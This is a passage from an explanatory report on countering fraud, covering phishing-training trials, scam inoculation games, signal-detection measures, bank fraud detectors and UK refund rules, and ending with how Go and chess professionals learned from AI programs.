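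Across the ten emails, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The table shows seven of the emails, with a simple average for the four trained groups.

| Subject of the fake email | Untrained staff who clicked | Trained staff who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.8% |
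| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

The email's story affected the click rate far more than the training did. Among all recipients, 1.8% clicked on the Outlook email and 30.8% on the one about vacation policy. An attacker who tries several stories can therefore raise the click rate by much more than this training lowers it.

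Apart from one email that some staff received twice, each message was new to its recipient, so the trial tested whether lessons carried over to a new story. They did, slightly, but every attack was of the same kind, an email with a link. Training on the exact email a person had fallen for worked no better overall than general advice.

One reason for the weak result is that few people studied the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. People who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later fake than those who were offered one but didn't finish it. This may be because careful people are more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues think the exercise itself may have helped, because people who finished a static page showed no such benefit. But answering a series of questions takes more commitment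 than scrolling to the bottom of a page, so the people who finished exercises may also differ from those who finished static pages.

Requiring everyone to take the training first doesn't clearly solve the problem. Rozema and Davis studied 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm. Most had to watch lectures, and half of those also did interactive exercises. Each employee then received one fake email within the next three months. Among trained staff, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of untrained staff, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the untrained group had only 462 people, so the comparison has a margin of error of almost three percentage points either way, and the study could have missed a benefit as small as the one in San Diego.

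In another large trial, training seemed to backfire. Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, worked with a company that sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half the employees saw a training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times in total, compared with 3,087 for the other half. In a survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, so some may have concluded that the company would protect them. Only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative.

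A short warning above the email saying that it looked suspicious worked much better. Employees who saw these warnings clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 times for an equally large group that saw none. A longer warning that listed the reasons was not significantly more effective. But the company put these warnings only on its own fake emails, so people may have learned that a warning always meant a fake. In normal use, a filter would also have to flag a new kind of message as suspicious before anyone saw a warning.

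The training page in Lain and colleagues' trial was voluntary. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, followed about 1,300 employees of 20 European companies who had to complete a short course after each mistake before resuming work. Successful attacks halved within six months. Compulsory training may well work better, but this study had no untrained group for comparison. Some of the fall could also have come from a change in the mix of fake emails, which ranged from one that fooled 36% of recipients to two that fooled nobody.

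In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 fake phishing campaigns that a university ran between 2016 and 2020, involving 19,341 staff. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Much of this gap is because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for that, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing a training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

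The increase was largest when the next email used the same persuasion cues as the previous one, such as authority, urgency or an appeal to curiosity. The higher estimate was about 11 points when the two emails shared all their cues and four points when they shared none. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people learned well from examples, because they had just seen those tricks explained.

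The design of the training page seemed to matter. Pages that dealt with emotions or mental shortcuts removed most of the increase, and adding an appeal to report suspicious emails removed nearly all of it. Pages that marked up the email's warning signs made the increase slightly larger. This fits the idea that understanding manipulation carries over better than learning surface cues. But the university did not assign the pages at random, and with only 17 campaigns, other differences between the emails could explain the pattern.

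These trials used email, so they can't show whether the training would help against a cloned voice on the phone. Lain and colleagues' partner company planned an email imitating CEO fraud, the old trick behind the Fideuram loss, but cancelled it because the simulation caused confusion inside the company.

### Teaching the methods of con artists

Psychological inoculation is an attempt to teach people how manipulation itself works. The psychologist William McGuire proposed in the 1960s that people could build resistance to persuasion by seeing a weakened version of it along with a rebuttal, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a virus. Researchers have since used the idea in games and short videos.

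Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025), in *ShieldUp!*, tested a mobile game that trains people to recognise scams. It takes players through realistic frauds and then explains the methods, such as false authority, invented deadlines and small requests that gradually grow. They randomly assigned 3,000 people in India to three groups. One played ShieldUp! for about 15 minutes, another watched awareness videos and read safety tips, and the third played an unrelated game. Everyone then judged ten interactive scenes, five scams and five genuine.

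The ShieldUp! players identified more scams than either of the other groups, and 21 days later they still did better than they had before the game. Immediately after playing, they had also become more suspicious of genuine cashback rewards and discounts, but this had worn off by the 21-day test.

The three-week result is encouraging for a 15-minute game, but the team invited only the ShieldUp! and awareness groups back, so nobody knows how the dinosaur players would have scored on similar scenes a third time. The game and the test also drew on the same 31 stories from Indian scam victims, so players had to recognise familiar types of scam, such as fake jobs and courier fraud, in new scenes. Roy and colleagues argue that knowing the methods should protect people in unfamiliar situations too. This is plausible, but they did not test players on a type of scam that the game had left out.

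In *ImmuniFraug*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Chinese students talk to an AI scammer with a voice and a face. It kept up the pressure if they hesitated, and afterwards explained how it had tried to win their trust. Each student practised on one of ten common frauds, while a comparison group read official material about the same fraud. Among 846 students, those who had faced the AI scored better on an eight-question quiz straight afterwards. The quiz tested more than whether students could spot a repeat of the same conversation, but answering questions calmly is much easier than resisting a skilled caller.

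Lessons about deception may fail under emotional pressure, which con artists try to create. *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* describes an experiment in which a warning about scams made people judge a deceptive advertisement as more manipulative only if they were thinking about it carefully. People responding to the advertisement's emotional appeal did not benefit, apparently because they failed to recall the warning.

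Most research on inoculation concerns misleading news instead of scams. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) reports that players of a 15-minute game called Bad News became more resistant to real viral posts that used the methods it teaches, even though those posts weren't part of the training. Noticing when to apply the lesson is harder. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* reports that inoculation had little effect when people scrolled through a realistic feed, with no question beside each post to remind them that it might be manipulative. An employee's inbox is more like that feed than like a test that asks about each message.

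### Better judgement or more suspicion

To tell whether training has improved people's judgement, researchers have to test them on honest messages as well as scams, because someone who calls every message a scam will catch every scam. Testing on both lets them separate discrimination, which is the ability to tell deceptive messages from honest ones, from response bias, which is the readiness to call any message deceptive.

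Suppose that before training people detect 60% of scams and wrongly reject 30% of genuine messages. Afterwards they detect 75% of scams but reject 46% of genuine messages. The usual measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of scams detected and F is the share of genuine messages rejected. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Response bias is

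c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

and is lower the more readily people cry scam.

| | Scams detected | Genuine messages rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| More suspicious | 75% | 46% | 0.77 | −0.29 |
| Better judgement | 75% | 30% | 1.20 | −0.08 |

In the second row, people catch a quarter more scams than before but are no better at telling scams from genuine messages. In the third row, people catch as many scams as those in the second, without rejecting any more genuine messages than before. A test that contained only scams would give both groups the same score.

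When scams are rare, extra suspicion mostly blocks genuine messages. If ten messages in 1,000 are scams, the suspicious group catches 1.5 more of them on average and rejects about 158 more genuine messages, or roughly 106 for each extra scam. An office this suspicious would get little done. But extra caution can be worthwhile when a mistake costs millions and a check takes one phone call. If a bank rings back before every very large transfer, nobody has to judge which requests are false.

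*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) re-examined five studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!, to separate better discrimination from greater suspicion. Participants had rated news items on a scale, so the paper could compare detections with false alarms at every possible cut-off, from the most trusting to the most suspicious. Plotting one against the other gives a curve that rises higher when people discriminate better. Where the true and false items were comparable, playing the games did not raise the curve, but it made people call more of both the true and the false items false.

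Inoculation researchers answered with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable information from misinformation without making them more suspicious overall. Sander van der Linden, a member of the team, also advised the makers of ShieldUp!, so he has a stake in the method. That doesn't invalidate the result, and pooling 33 experiments can reveal a small improvement that five studies miss.

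Results for individual games still conflict. An earlier study in India found that Bad News improved discrimination, and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis still found the improvement. *Re-examining the bad news game* reports a new Indian test that found no significant change in discrimination. The researchers had fixed their analysis in advance, and they swapped the sets of headlines that people saw before and after playing, in case one set was easier. Inoculation probably can improve judgement of misleading news, but the benefit seems small enough to depend on which game people play and which items they judge.

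The phishing trials leave the same question open. Ho and colleagues counted clicks on fake emails but not how often trained staff ignored real ones, so even the 1.7-point improvement might partly reflect extra suspicion. The ShieldUp! study also tested players on genuine offers. If they really kept their gains on scams while their distrust of genuine offers faded, they had become better at telling the two apart, at least for the types of scam they had practised.

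### How far the lessons reach, and how long they last

| Study | What the test contained | When the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | New stories, same kind of email attack | Monthly for eight months, with more training after each click |
| Rozema and Davis | New emails, same kind of attack | Once, within three months |
| Roy and colleagues | New scenes, familiar types of scam | Immediately and after 21 days |
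| Yuan and colleagues | General quiz about fraud | Immediately |

The strongest evidence of transfer is that practice helps people spot new examples of the kind of deception they trained on, though usually only slightly. None of the four studies in the table tested whether trained people resisted a kind of scam that was absent from their training. Teaching people how manipulation works is still the most promising approach to new kinds of scam, mainly because the reasoning behind it is sound.

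Lessons also seem to fade within months. Ho and colleagues cite earlier studies in which improved scores on security quizzes had disappeared after four or five months, and one in which they lasted only a month. At San Diego, employees who took the compulsory annual course in the past 30 days clicked about as often as those who took it more than a year earlier. Either the benefit had gone within weeks or the course never had much effect on clicking. Inoculation research adds little evidence yet on how long training lasts, because 35 of the 42 studies in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* measured the effect only immediately afterwards.

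If the effect of training fades after a few months, an annual course leaves people unprepared for most of the year. More frequent practice might help, as Tóth and colleagues' results suggest, but each session takes time from everyone, including the many people who won't be targeted before its effect fades.

### When one person warns the rest

A company can stop a phishing campaign even if most of its employees would fall for it, if somebody reports the message early and the security team acts. The company that worked with Lain and colleagues gave about 21,000 employees a reporting button in their email program. Around 10% of the reports of fake emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30–40% within half an hour. From these figures, Lain and colleagues estimate that if 100 people received the same phishing email, between eight and 25 would report it, and at least one report would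 very likely arrive in the first five minutes.

The more people receive an email, the more likely it is that at least one of them clicks, which makes individual training look weak. If 20 people receive an email and each independently has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that somebody clicks is 88%. Reducing each person's chance to 8.3%, an improvement of the size Ho and colleagues measured, only lowers the overall chance to 82%. But having more recipients also helps defenders, because it makes at least one report more likely. About 6% of recipients reported even the least-reported fake email in Lain and colleagues' trial. At that rate, 100 recipients would produce at least one report more than 99% of the time.

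Reporting also lets a company benefit from employees' extra suspicion, because wrongly reporting a genuine invoice does very little harm, unlike wrongly deleting it. Only 68% of the reports in the trial were correct, or 79% if reports of spam count as correct. Software caught most of the mistakes and left the IT department about 1.5 emails a day to check by hand. Employees kept reporting at a steady rate for the full 15 months, and those told they had been right reported more.

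Employees also used the button to report real phishing emails, sending in 918 reports in the last five months. By searching for similar messages, Lain and colleagues linked these reports to 252 large campaigns with 28,830 emails. The company could have detected these campaigns soon after they began.

Someone often clicks on a fake email before anyone reports it. Rozema and Davis compared the times of the first click and the first report for 17 fake emails that drew both. The report came first for nine of them, typically by about half an hour, which is too short for a security team that checks its reports twice a day. Training did not significantly improve the odds that a report would come first. But a report that arrives after the first click can still protect everyone who has not opened the message, and it can prompt the company to look for people who have already clicked. Some victims also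 report the email themselves. In Lain and colleagues' trial, 6% of the untrained employees who fell for a fake email did so immediately afterwards.

A collective alarm should work better than training against new tactics, because the person who raises it needn't understand the method. An assistant who knows that the chief executive is on a plane can tell that a call in his voice is suspicious, even if the imitation is perfect. The company then has to investigate that call, rather than prepare thousands of people for every possible deception.

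The alarm requires several people to receive something similar. If AI writes a different message for every target, a report about one gives the security team less to search for. The Fideuram chairman dealt with a private message and a private call, so no colleague could notice anything odd until the request reached the people who had to send the money. The other potential victims of attacks like this are mostly at other banks, and a report can help them only if the first bank shares it quickly.

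## How banks' detectors and payment rules cope with new kinds of fraud

Victims of the same fraud rarely know each other, but a bank can compare payments from thousands of customers at once, so it may notice a fraud that none of the victims recognised. Banks do this with software that scores payments for risk. They also use safeguards that work whatever story the criminal told.

British banks distinguish two kinds of payment fraud. In unauthorised fraud, a criminal uses somebody else's card or account. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the criminal persuades the account holder to send the money. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, puts losses in 2025 at £703 million for unauthorised fraud and £576 million for APP fraud. The banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take without authorisation. APP fraud is harder to stop because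 the person logging in is the real customer.

### How a fraud detector learns

Developers start with past payments that the bank has labelled honest or fraudulent. They describe each payment by features, such as the amount, the time of day and whether the customer has paid the receiving account before. A program finds combinations of features that are more common in fraud and uses them to score each new payment. The bank then blocks or checks any payment that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also stops more honest payments.

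Because fraud is rare, most alerts are false even when the detector is good. If a share π of payments is fraudulent, and the detector catches a share r of the frauds and wrongly flags a share f of the honest payments, the share of alerts that are right is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a detector catches 90% of familiar frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments. Then criminals switch to a new kind of fraud, and the detector catches only half of the new frauds. The last row of the table assumes that the bank could catch 90% again by lowering the detector's threshold until it flagged 5% of honest payments.

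| Per 100,000 payments | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar fraud | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8.3% |
| New kind, same threshold | 50 | 50 | 999 | 4.8% |
| New kind, lower threshold | 90 | 10 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

When the new fraud arrives, missed frauds increase fivefold, but the total number of alerts hardly changes, from 1,089 to 1,049, so staff who watch only their workload would see nothing wrong. Lowering the threshold adds many hours of checking. One alert about a suspicious cheque can take up to 20 minutes to check, according to *ChequeMark* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Royal Bank of Canada staff. At that rate, the alerts in the first row would take 363 hours to check and those in the last row 1,695.

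### When the fraud changes

A fraud detector becomes less accurate when the patterns it learned change, a problem called concept drift. Developers can retrain it on newer payments, but only once they know which were fraudulent, and they usually learn this from customer complaints. For investment scams, those complaints may take as long as 18 months on average to arrive, according to claims data cited in Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026).

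A bank that blocks a payment may also never learn whether it was legitimate, whereas if the bank lets a fraud through, the victim eventually reports it. A detector can therefore keep making the same false alarm because nothing in its training data corrects it.

Detectors can lose most of their value on attacks their developers did not have in mind. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), researchers wrote 26 types of attack on computer networks, tuned several detectors using only the first 16, and compared how many attacks the detectors caught among those 16 types and among the other 10.

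| Tuned detector | Types used for tuning | Types left out |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 85% | 22% |
| Graph fusion | 97% | 30% |
| Rarity-weighted fusion | 90% | 22% |
| Mixed | 93% | 26% |

All four detectors lost between 63 and 68 percentage points on the later attack types, which suggests that a bank can't judge its readiness for new frauds by its success against old ones. The detectors were tested on security alerts in generated data, so a payment detector might lose more or less. The later attack types may also have been harder to catch in general.

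Retraining helps, but it can come too late for a short burst of fraud. In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) replayed nine weeks of payments at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase to compare a standard detector that was never retrained with the same detector retrained periodically. Whether a payment was fraudulent became known only two weeks later. Over the whole period, retraining raised the share of frauds caught by about four percentage points. In the eighth week, criminals made 206 small, coordinated fraudulent payments. Retraining raised the share of these caught by nine points, but the retrained detector still missed much of the burst because it had last been retrained before the pattern appeared.

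A language model given no labelled examples of the burst caught 38 percentage points more of it than the detector without retraining. The model compared each payment with the same customer's recent ones. It also blocked slightly more payments overall, but Tan and colleagues report that the result held when every system blocked 6% of payments. When the model was given each payment alone, it did worse over the nine weeks than the standard detector.

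The same model's detection rate for the 55 most valuable frauds was 16 percentage points lower than the standard detector's. Tan and colleagues corrected this by having a second model propose new rules each week, which an ordinary program tested against known outcomes before using them. The combined system's detection rate for these frauds was 11 points higher than the standard detector's. Testing the rules mattered, because models that only kept written notes on their past mistakes blocked far too many payments: between 15% and 41%, depending on the model, in a sample where only 5% were fraudulent. The team was testing its own system, and Coinbase allowed it to publish only differences between systems, so outsiders can't tell how many frauds got through.

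### Looking for anything unusual

Anomaly detection avoids the wait for labels. The program learns what is normal and flags whatever differs from it, so it doesn't need labeled examples of fraud.

One common method, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random until each payment is on its own. An unusual payment takes fewer splits to separate from the rest. Its score is

s = 2^(−h/c)

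where h is the average number of splits it took and c is the average for a data set of that size. A typical payment scores 0.5, while one that took a quarter of the usual number of splits scores 0.84. The program doesn't need to have seen a fraud before.

*A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that, on computer networks, detectors trained on labelled attacks became significantly worse against classes of attack absent from their training, and that anomaly detectors, which flag unusual behaviour, outperformed them. But unusual behaviour is often innocent, such as a customer's payment for a house, and a criminal who asks for several modest sums may not stand out. In another test in *Dynamic Reasoning*, a system that apparently used baselines of normal behaviour caught 89% of 70 simulated cases of wrongdoing by insiders, but it also raised 291 false alarms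 a day, and only one alert in 200 was right.

Banks can combine the approaches. Xu and colleagues took a detector trained on labelled fraud and added an isolation forest and a model that uses links between accounts. When they changed the pattern of fraud in their synthetic data, the combination scored 83.8% on a measure that balances frauds caught against false alarms, compared with 82.8% for the original detector alone. This would be a real gain if it held on actual payments, though it is small for two extra models.

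### Detecting cloned voices and faces

Deepfake detectors have a similar weakness. They learn to recognise traces that particular generators leave in a recording, such as odd blending at the edge of a face, and a newer generator may leave different ones.

Deepfake-Eval-2024 tested detectors on fake videos, recordings and images that people had circulated in 2024. Openly available detectors scored 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than they had on older test collections. Commercial detectors and detectors retrained on part of the new material did better, but still fell short of the accuracy expected of human forensic experts. New generators may not be the only reason for the lower scores, because circulated files are also often compressed or edited and come in many languages. A bank would face the same complications on a phone call.

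Even a perfect deepfake detector would miss a con artist who used his own voice. It could also flag an honest caller whose phone company uses AI to clean up the sound. The bank mainly needs to know whether the caller is authorised to move the money, and it can check that without analysing the voice.

### Safeguards that ignore the story

The simplest such check is to call the person back on a number already on file, which works even against a perfect imitation because the criminal doesn't receive the call. It fails if the employee uses a number from the suspicious message, or if the real person has been deceived too. Fideuram's chairman believed the request, so his staff would have needed to call Intesa's chief executive or the law firm instead.

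The UK's payee-name check, called Confirmation of Payee, automatically tells customers whether the name they typed matches the name on the receiving account. The largest banking groups introduced it from 2020, and Frontier Economics says those groups handled around 90% of transactions on the two main bank-transfer systems.

The check helps when customers think they are paying somebody they know. UK Finance calls such cases malicious redirection, which includes false invoices, CEO fraud and police impersonation. They made up more than half of the £421 million lost to APP fraud in 2020. In 2025 they cost £139 million, at least a third less, over a period when voice cloning became cheap. CEO fraud cost only £5.6 million in 2025, although a single loss as large as Fideuram's would make that figure several times larger.

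The other frauds involve what UK Finance calls a malicious payee, such as a fake shop, a fake investment or a fake romantic partner. The name usually matches because the victim intends to pay that person. Losses to these frauds more than doubled, from less than £210 million in 2020 to £437 million in 2025. Some investment scams confirmed in 2025 will have started years earlier, so the increase in new scams may have been less sudden. Criminals may also have changed their methods because of the name check, or because fake investments pay better. In either case, the name check worked well against impersonation but did very little to stop people who used no false name.

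Many banks send a one-time passcode to the customer's phone, and criminals now talk customers into reading it out. A passkey leaves the customer no code to read out, because it stores a secret on the device and works only on the bank's genuine website. But it can't stop customers from logging in themselves and sending their savings to a fake investment fund.

Passcodes have reduced the damage even though criminals get around them. UK Finance credits them and related checks with lowering the average loss per case of card fraud, which fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. However, the number of cases rose, and total card losses stayed close to £600 million. Chips have been more effective. Losses to counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, because criminals can copy a magnetic stripe but cannot easily copy a chip. Chips removed the weakness itself, as memory-safe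 languages did for software, so banks no longer had to detect each attempt to exploit it.

Delaying a payment gives the victim time to think and the bank time to ask questions. Banks recover little once the money has gone. In Frontier's data, they got back 16% of the value of the APP claims they had to refund. Since October 2024, UK law has let banks hold a payment for up to three extra days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, so a person or a detector must first find the payment suspicious. Delaying every transfer would remove that condition, but it would be a heavy burden. In the year after October 2024, about £116 of every £1 million sent through Faster Payments, the UK's instant transfer system, went to APP fraud. Banks would have held up about £8,600 in other payments for each pound of fraud.

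A trained person can make a shorter delay useful. In April 2025, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 came back to their bank branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. A member of staff called the police, who found the roofers waiting outside and arrested them. UK Finance says such calls, made under the Banking Protocol scheme, kept £58.8 million from criminals in 2025.

### Making banks pay

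Banks had limited reason to invest in these safeguards while customers bore the losses. The consumer group Which? formally complained to the regulator about this in September 2016. Many large banks adopted a voluntary refund code in 2019. In 2023, its members refunded 68% of the money their customers had lost to APP fraud, compared with 17% at firms outside the code.

On October 7, 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator made refunds compulsory for most APP fraud against individuals, charities and very small businesses. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, up to a total of £85,000 per claim. They may deduct up to £100, and may refuse customers who ignored warnings or were otherwise very careless, unless the customer was vulnerable. The rule doesn't cover international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or most payments between a customer's own accounts.

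The largest change was making the receiving bank pay half, because few receiving banks had paid anything before. Stolen money has to arrive in somebody's account, often that of a "money mule" who passes it on. A bank can watch for accounts that behave this way without knowing whether the victim was deceived by a fake romance, a fake tax bill or a new story devised by AI. Firms told Frontier Economics that the rule had helped them justify spending on this kind of monitoring. One firm that had not belonged to the code said its new liability led to a review by its chief executive, new detection models and holds on risky payments. Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

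Frontier, which the PSR commissioned to evaluate the rule, estimates that losses on Faster Payments were 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a reduction equivalent to £73 million a year. The estimate allows for a seasonal peak in summer and counts only scams that victims reported within six months.

The rule took effect for every firm at once, so Frontier had no comparison group. Losses were also falling before then, and Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* shows them 18% lower in the first half of 2024 than a year earlier. Banks knew the final terms by then and may have been preparing, but something else could have caused the fall.

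Frontier's best evidence is that the firms with the most to lose improved most. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%. Among the five that had received the least, the largest cut was 23%, and some made no cut at all. Firms with an unusually bad year tend to improve afterwards anyway, and criminals may have moved their accounts to other banks, so part of this pattern could have appeared without the rule. Still, the pattern and the firms' accounts of their own decisions together make a fairly good case that the rule reduced fraud.

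### Losses up to 2026

Reported APP losses have risen nationally since the rule began, which seems to contradict Frontier. The figures up to 2025 come from UK Finance's annual report, and those for 2026 come from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

| Period | APP losses | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £421 million | 154,614 |
| 2021 | £583 million | 195,996 |
| 2022 | £485 million | 207,372 |
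| 2023 | £460 million | 232,427 |
| 2024 | £484 million | 231,474 |
| 2025 | £576 million | 248,070 |
| January to June 2026 | £316 million | 138,345 |

Much of the conflict between UK Finance's and Frontier's figures comes from how they date frauds. UK Finance counts a fraud when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier counts it when the victim sends the money. An investment scam from 2023 can therefore add to UK Finance's losses for 2025. UK Finance also includes international payments and larger companies, which the rule leaves out.

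Late reports can't explain everything, though. Purchase scams, in which the buyer pays for goods that never arrive, made up about 69% of cases in the first half of 2026, and victims usually notice them fairly soon. Frontier also found that the number of fraudulent transfers rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mainly for smaller sums. Its data end that September, so the 21% fall may not have lasted.

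Losses appear to have risen during 2025 and then levelled off. Business Quarter reports that losses in the first half of 2026 were 22% higher than a year earlier. This implies losses of about £259 million in the first half of 2025 and therefore about £317 million in the second, roughly the same as in the first half of 2026. Claims under the rule fit this pattern. Banks closed about 58,400 refundable claims in the first quarter of 2026, 6% fewer than in the third quarter of 2025, according to PSR (2026).

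### Fraud that moved, and what honest customers paid

Some criminals seem to have shifted to payments the rule doesn't cover. Frontier estimates that personal losses through international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after three fairly stable years. Which? also points to a sharp increase in fraudulent transfers between accounts at the same bank, which the rule doesn't cover either. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges grew from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been rising since early 2023, well before the rule took effect.

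Whether the rule was worth its cost depends heavily on how much of the rise in international fraud it caused. Banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, so a £73 million reduction in fraud leaves a gain of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier adds £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported. If the rule also caused the whole £39 million rise in international fraud, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier thinks the true result is probably positive because fraud would otherwise have grown, which is plausible but hard to check.

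Other fraud has grown as well. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that organisations filed more than 220,000 cases with the UK's National Fraud Database in the first half of 2026, the most for any first half-year. Stolen identities and hijacked accounts drove the increase. Criminals may have turned to these because APP fraud became harder, but AI and the growth of online accounts could also explain the increase.

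Honest customers have faced more warnings, questions and delays, mainly when sending money abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges. Frontier found no clear sign that people use Faster Payments less as a result. It has no measure of the harm to people waiting for delayed payments, so its total probably understates the cost to customers.

Some feared that customers who expect a refund would take less care, but there is no sign of this so far. In the rule's first 18 months, banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had been careless, according to the PSR. This is weak evidence about how careful people were, because banks told Frontier that the carelessness exception is hard to use. Better evidence comes from a January 2025 survey in which only 24% of consumers knew the rule existed, since the rule can't make people less careful if they don't know about it.

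Singapore chose a narrower scheme, which began in December 2024. Banks and telecoms companies there must compensate victims of certain phishing scams if the companies have neglected specific duties. For example, a bank must impose a 12-hour wait before anyone can make risky changes from a newly registered device. The scheme excludes payments that the victim authorised, which the British rule mainly covers, but it makes telecoms companies share the responsibility, as British banks would like. In Britain, 58% of authorised push payment (APP) fraud cases in the first half of 2026 began on online platforms and another 16% on telecoms networks, yet only banks have to pay refunds.

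### Speed and reach

A bank can retrain a detector within weeks once it has labelled examples, but the British refund rule took effect eight years after Which? complained, and name checks took about four years. All of these are too slow for a burst of fraud that lasts a week, when only a defence already in place can help. In the Coinbase test, that defence was a model with access to each customer's recent payments.

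The changed rules protected against a wider range of frauds than the detectors did. Detectors trained on known attacks lost most of their ability when the attack changed, whereas name checks and call-backs work however good the imitation is. A bank that has to pay for a fraud also has reason to look for whatever method caused it. But much of the refund rule's effect came through detectors, because it gave banks a reason to buy better ones and to use them on the accounts where stolen money arrives, so rules and detectors share the credit.

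The rule covers only payments that fit its definitions, and criminals can switch to an uncovered type of payment much faster than a regulator can extend the rule. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* schedules a formal consultation on changes for December 2026, more than two years after the rule began. The rule also depends on the harm involving a bank payment. If an AI persuades somebody to hand over a password or change their vote, there may be no payment to check and no bank to hold liable.

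## How new AI-devised tactics are and whether people learn to counter them

Humans invented most of the frauds and software attacks that institutions have learned to stop, so games are a better place to study how people respond to machine-devised tactics. Some game-playing programs learned entirely by playing against themselves. Professionals have also recorded their games move by move for decades, which lets researchers see when an idea first appeared and how quickly people took it up.

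### Go players after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol with moves that surprised him and the commentators.

Professionals have played better since then. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. KataGo, a superhuman program, estimated how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play had changed little in 66 years, but rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory.

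Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game, and doing so hurt their play less. Before AlphaGo, the first original move of a game was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards it was 0.09 points worse.

Memorising the programs' moves can't fully explain the improvement. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from the one KataGo preferred, and these improved too. Moves after the 20th also improved, and by that point 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before.

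The improvement was slow to start. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) studied 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals and found hardly any change in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, when players could see its moves but not the calculations behind them. Players began to improve after October 2017, when anyone could download Leela Zero, a similar program. They could set up any position, see the program's estimate of each side's chances, and find out how it would answer a different move. Professionals who were doing military service without access to the new programs did not improve, which suggests that the others had not just needed 19 months to absorb AlphaGo's ideas.

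Even with these tools, the Korean players improved mainly in the first 50 moves. From move 51 to move 140, they stayed about as far behind the program as before. At this stage, fights in different parts of the board affect one another more, and positions rarely repeat from one game to the next.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly a change in one part of the board would affect the rest. This interdependence began to rise in professional games after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. Players now leave more fights unresolved, as the programs do. But players make errors at a higher rate as the fights accumulate, while strong programs seem to keep their error rate low. Professionals have apparently adopted a more complicated style without becoming equally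 good at handling it. AlphaGo can't be the whole cause, since the change began eight years before its victory in 2016.

### What people need in order to learn from a machine

Chess players have shown that experts can learn a machine's ideas from a few examples. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched inside AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess, for patterns that appeared in its games but not in human ones. They kept the patterns that another program could learn and turned them into puzzles for four grandmasters. The grandmasters tried one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for that set, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

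| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

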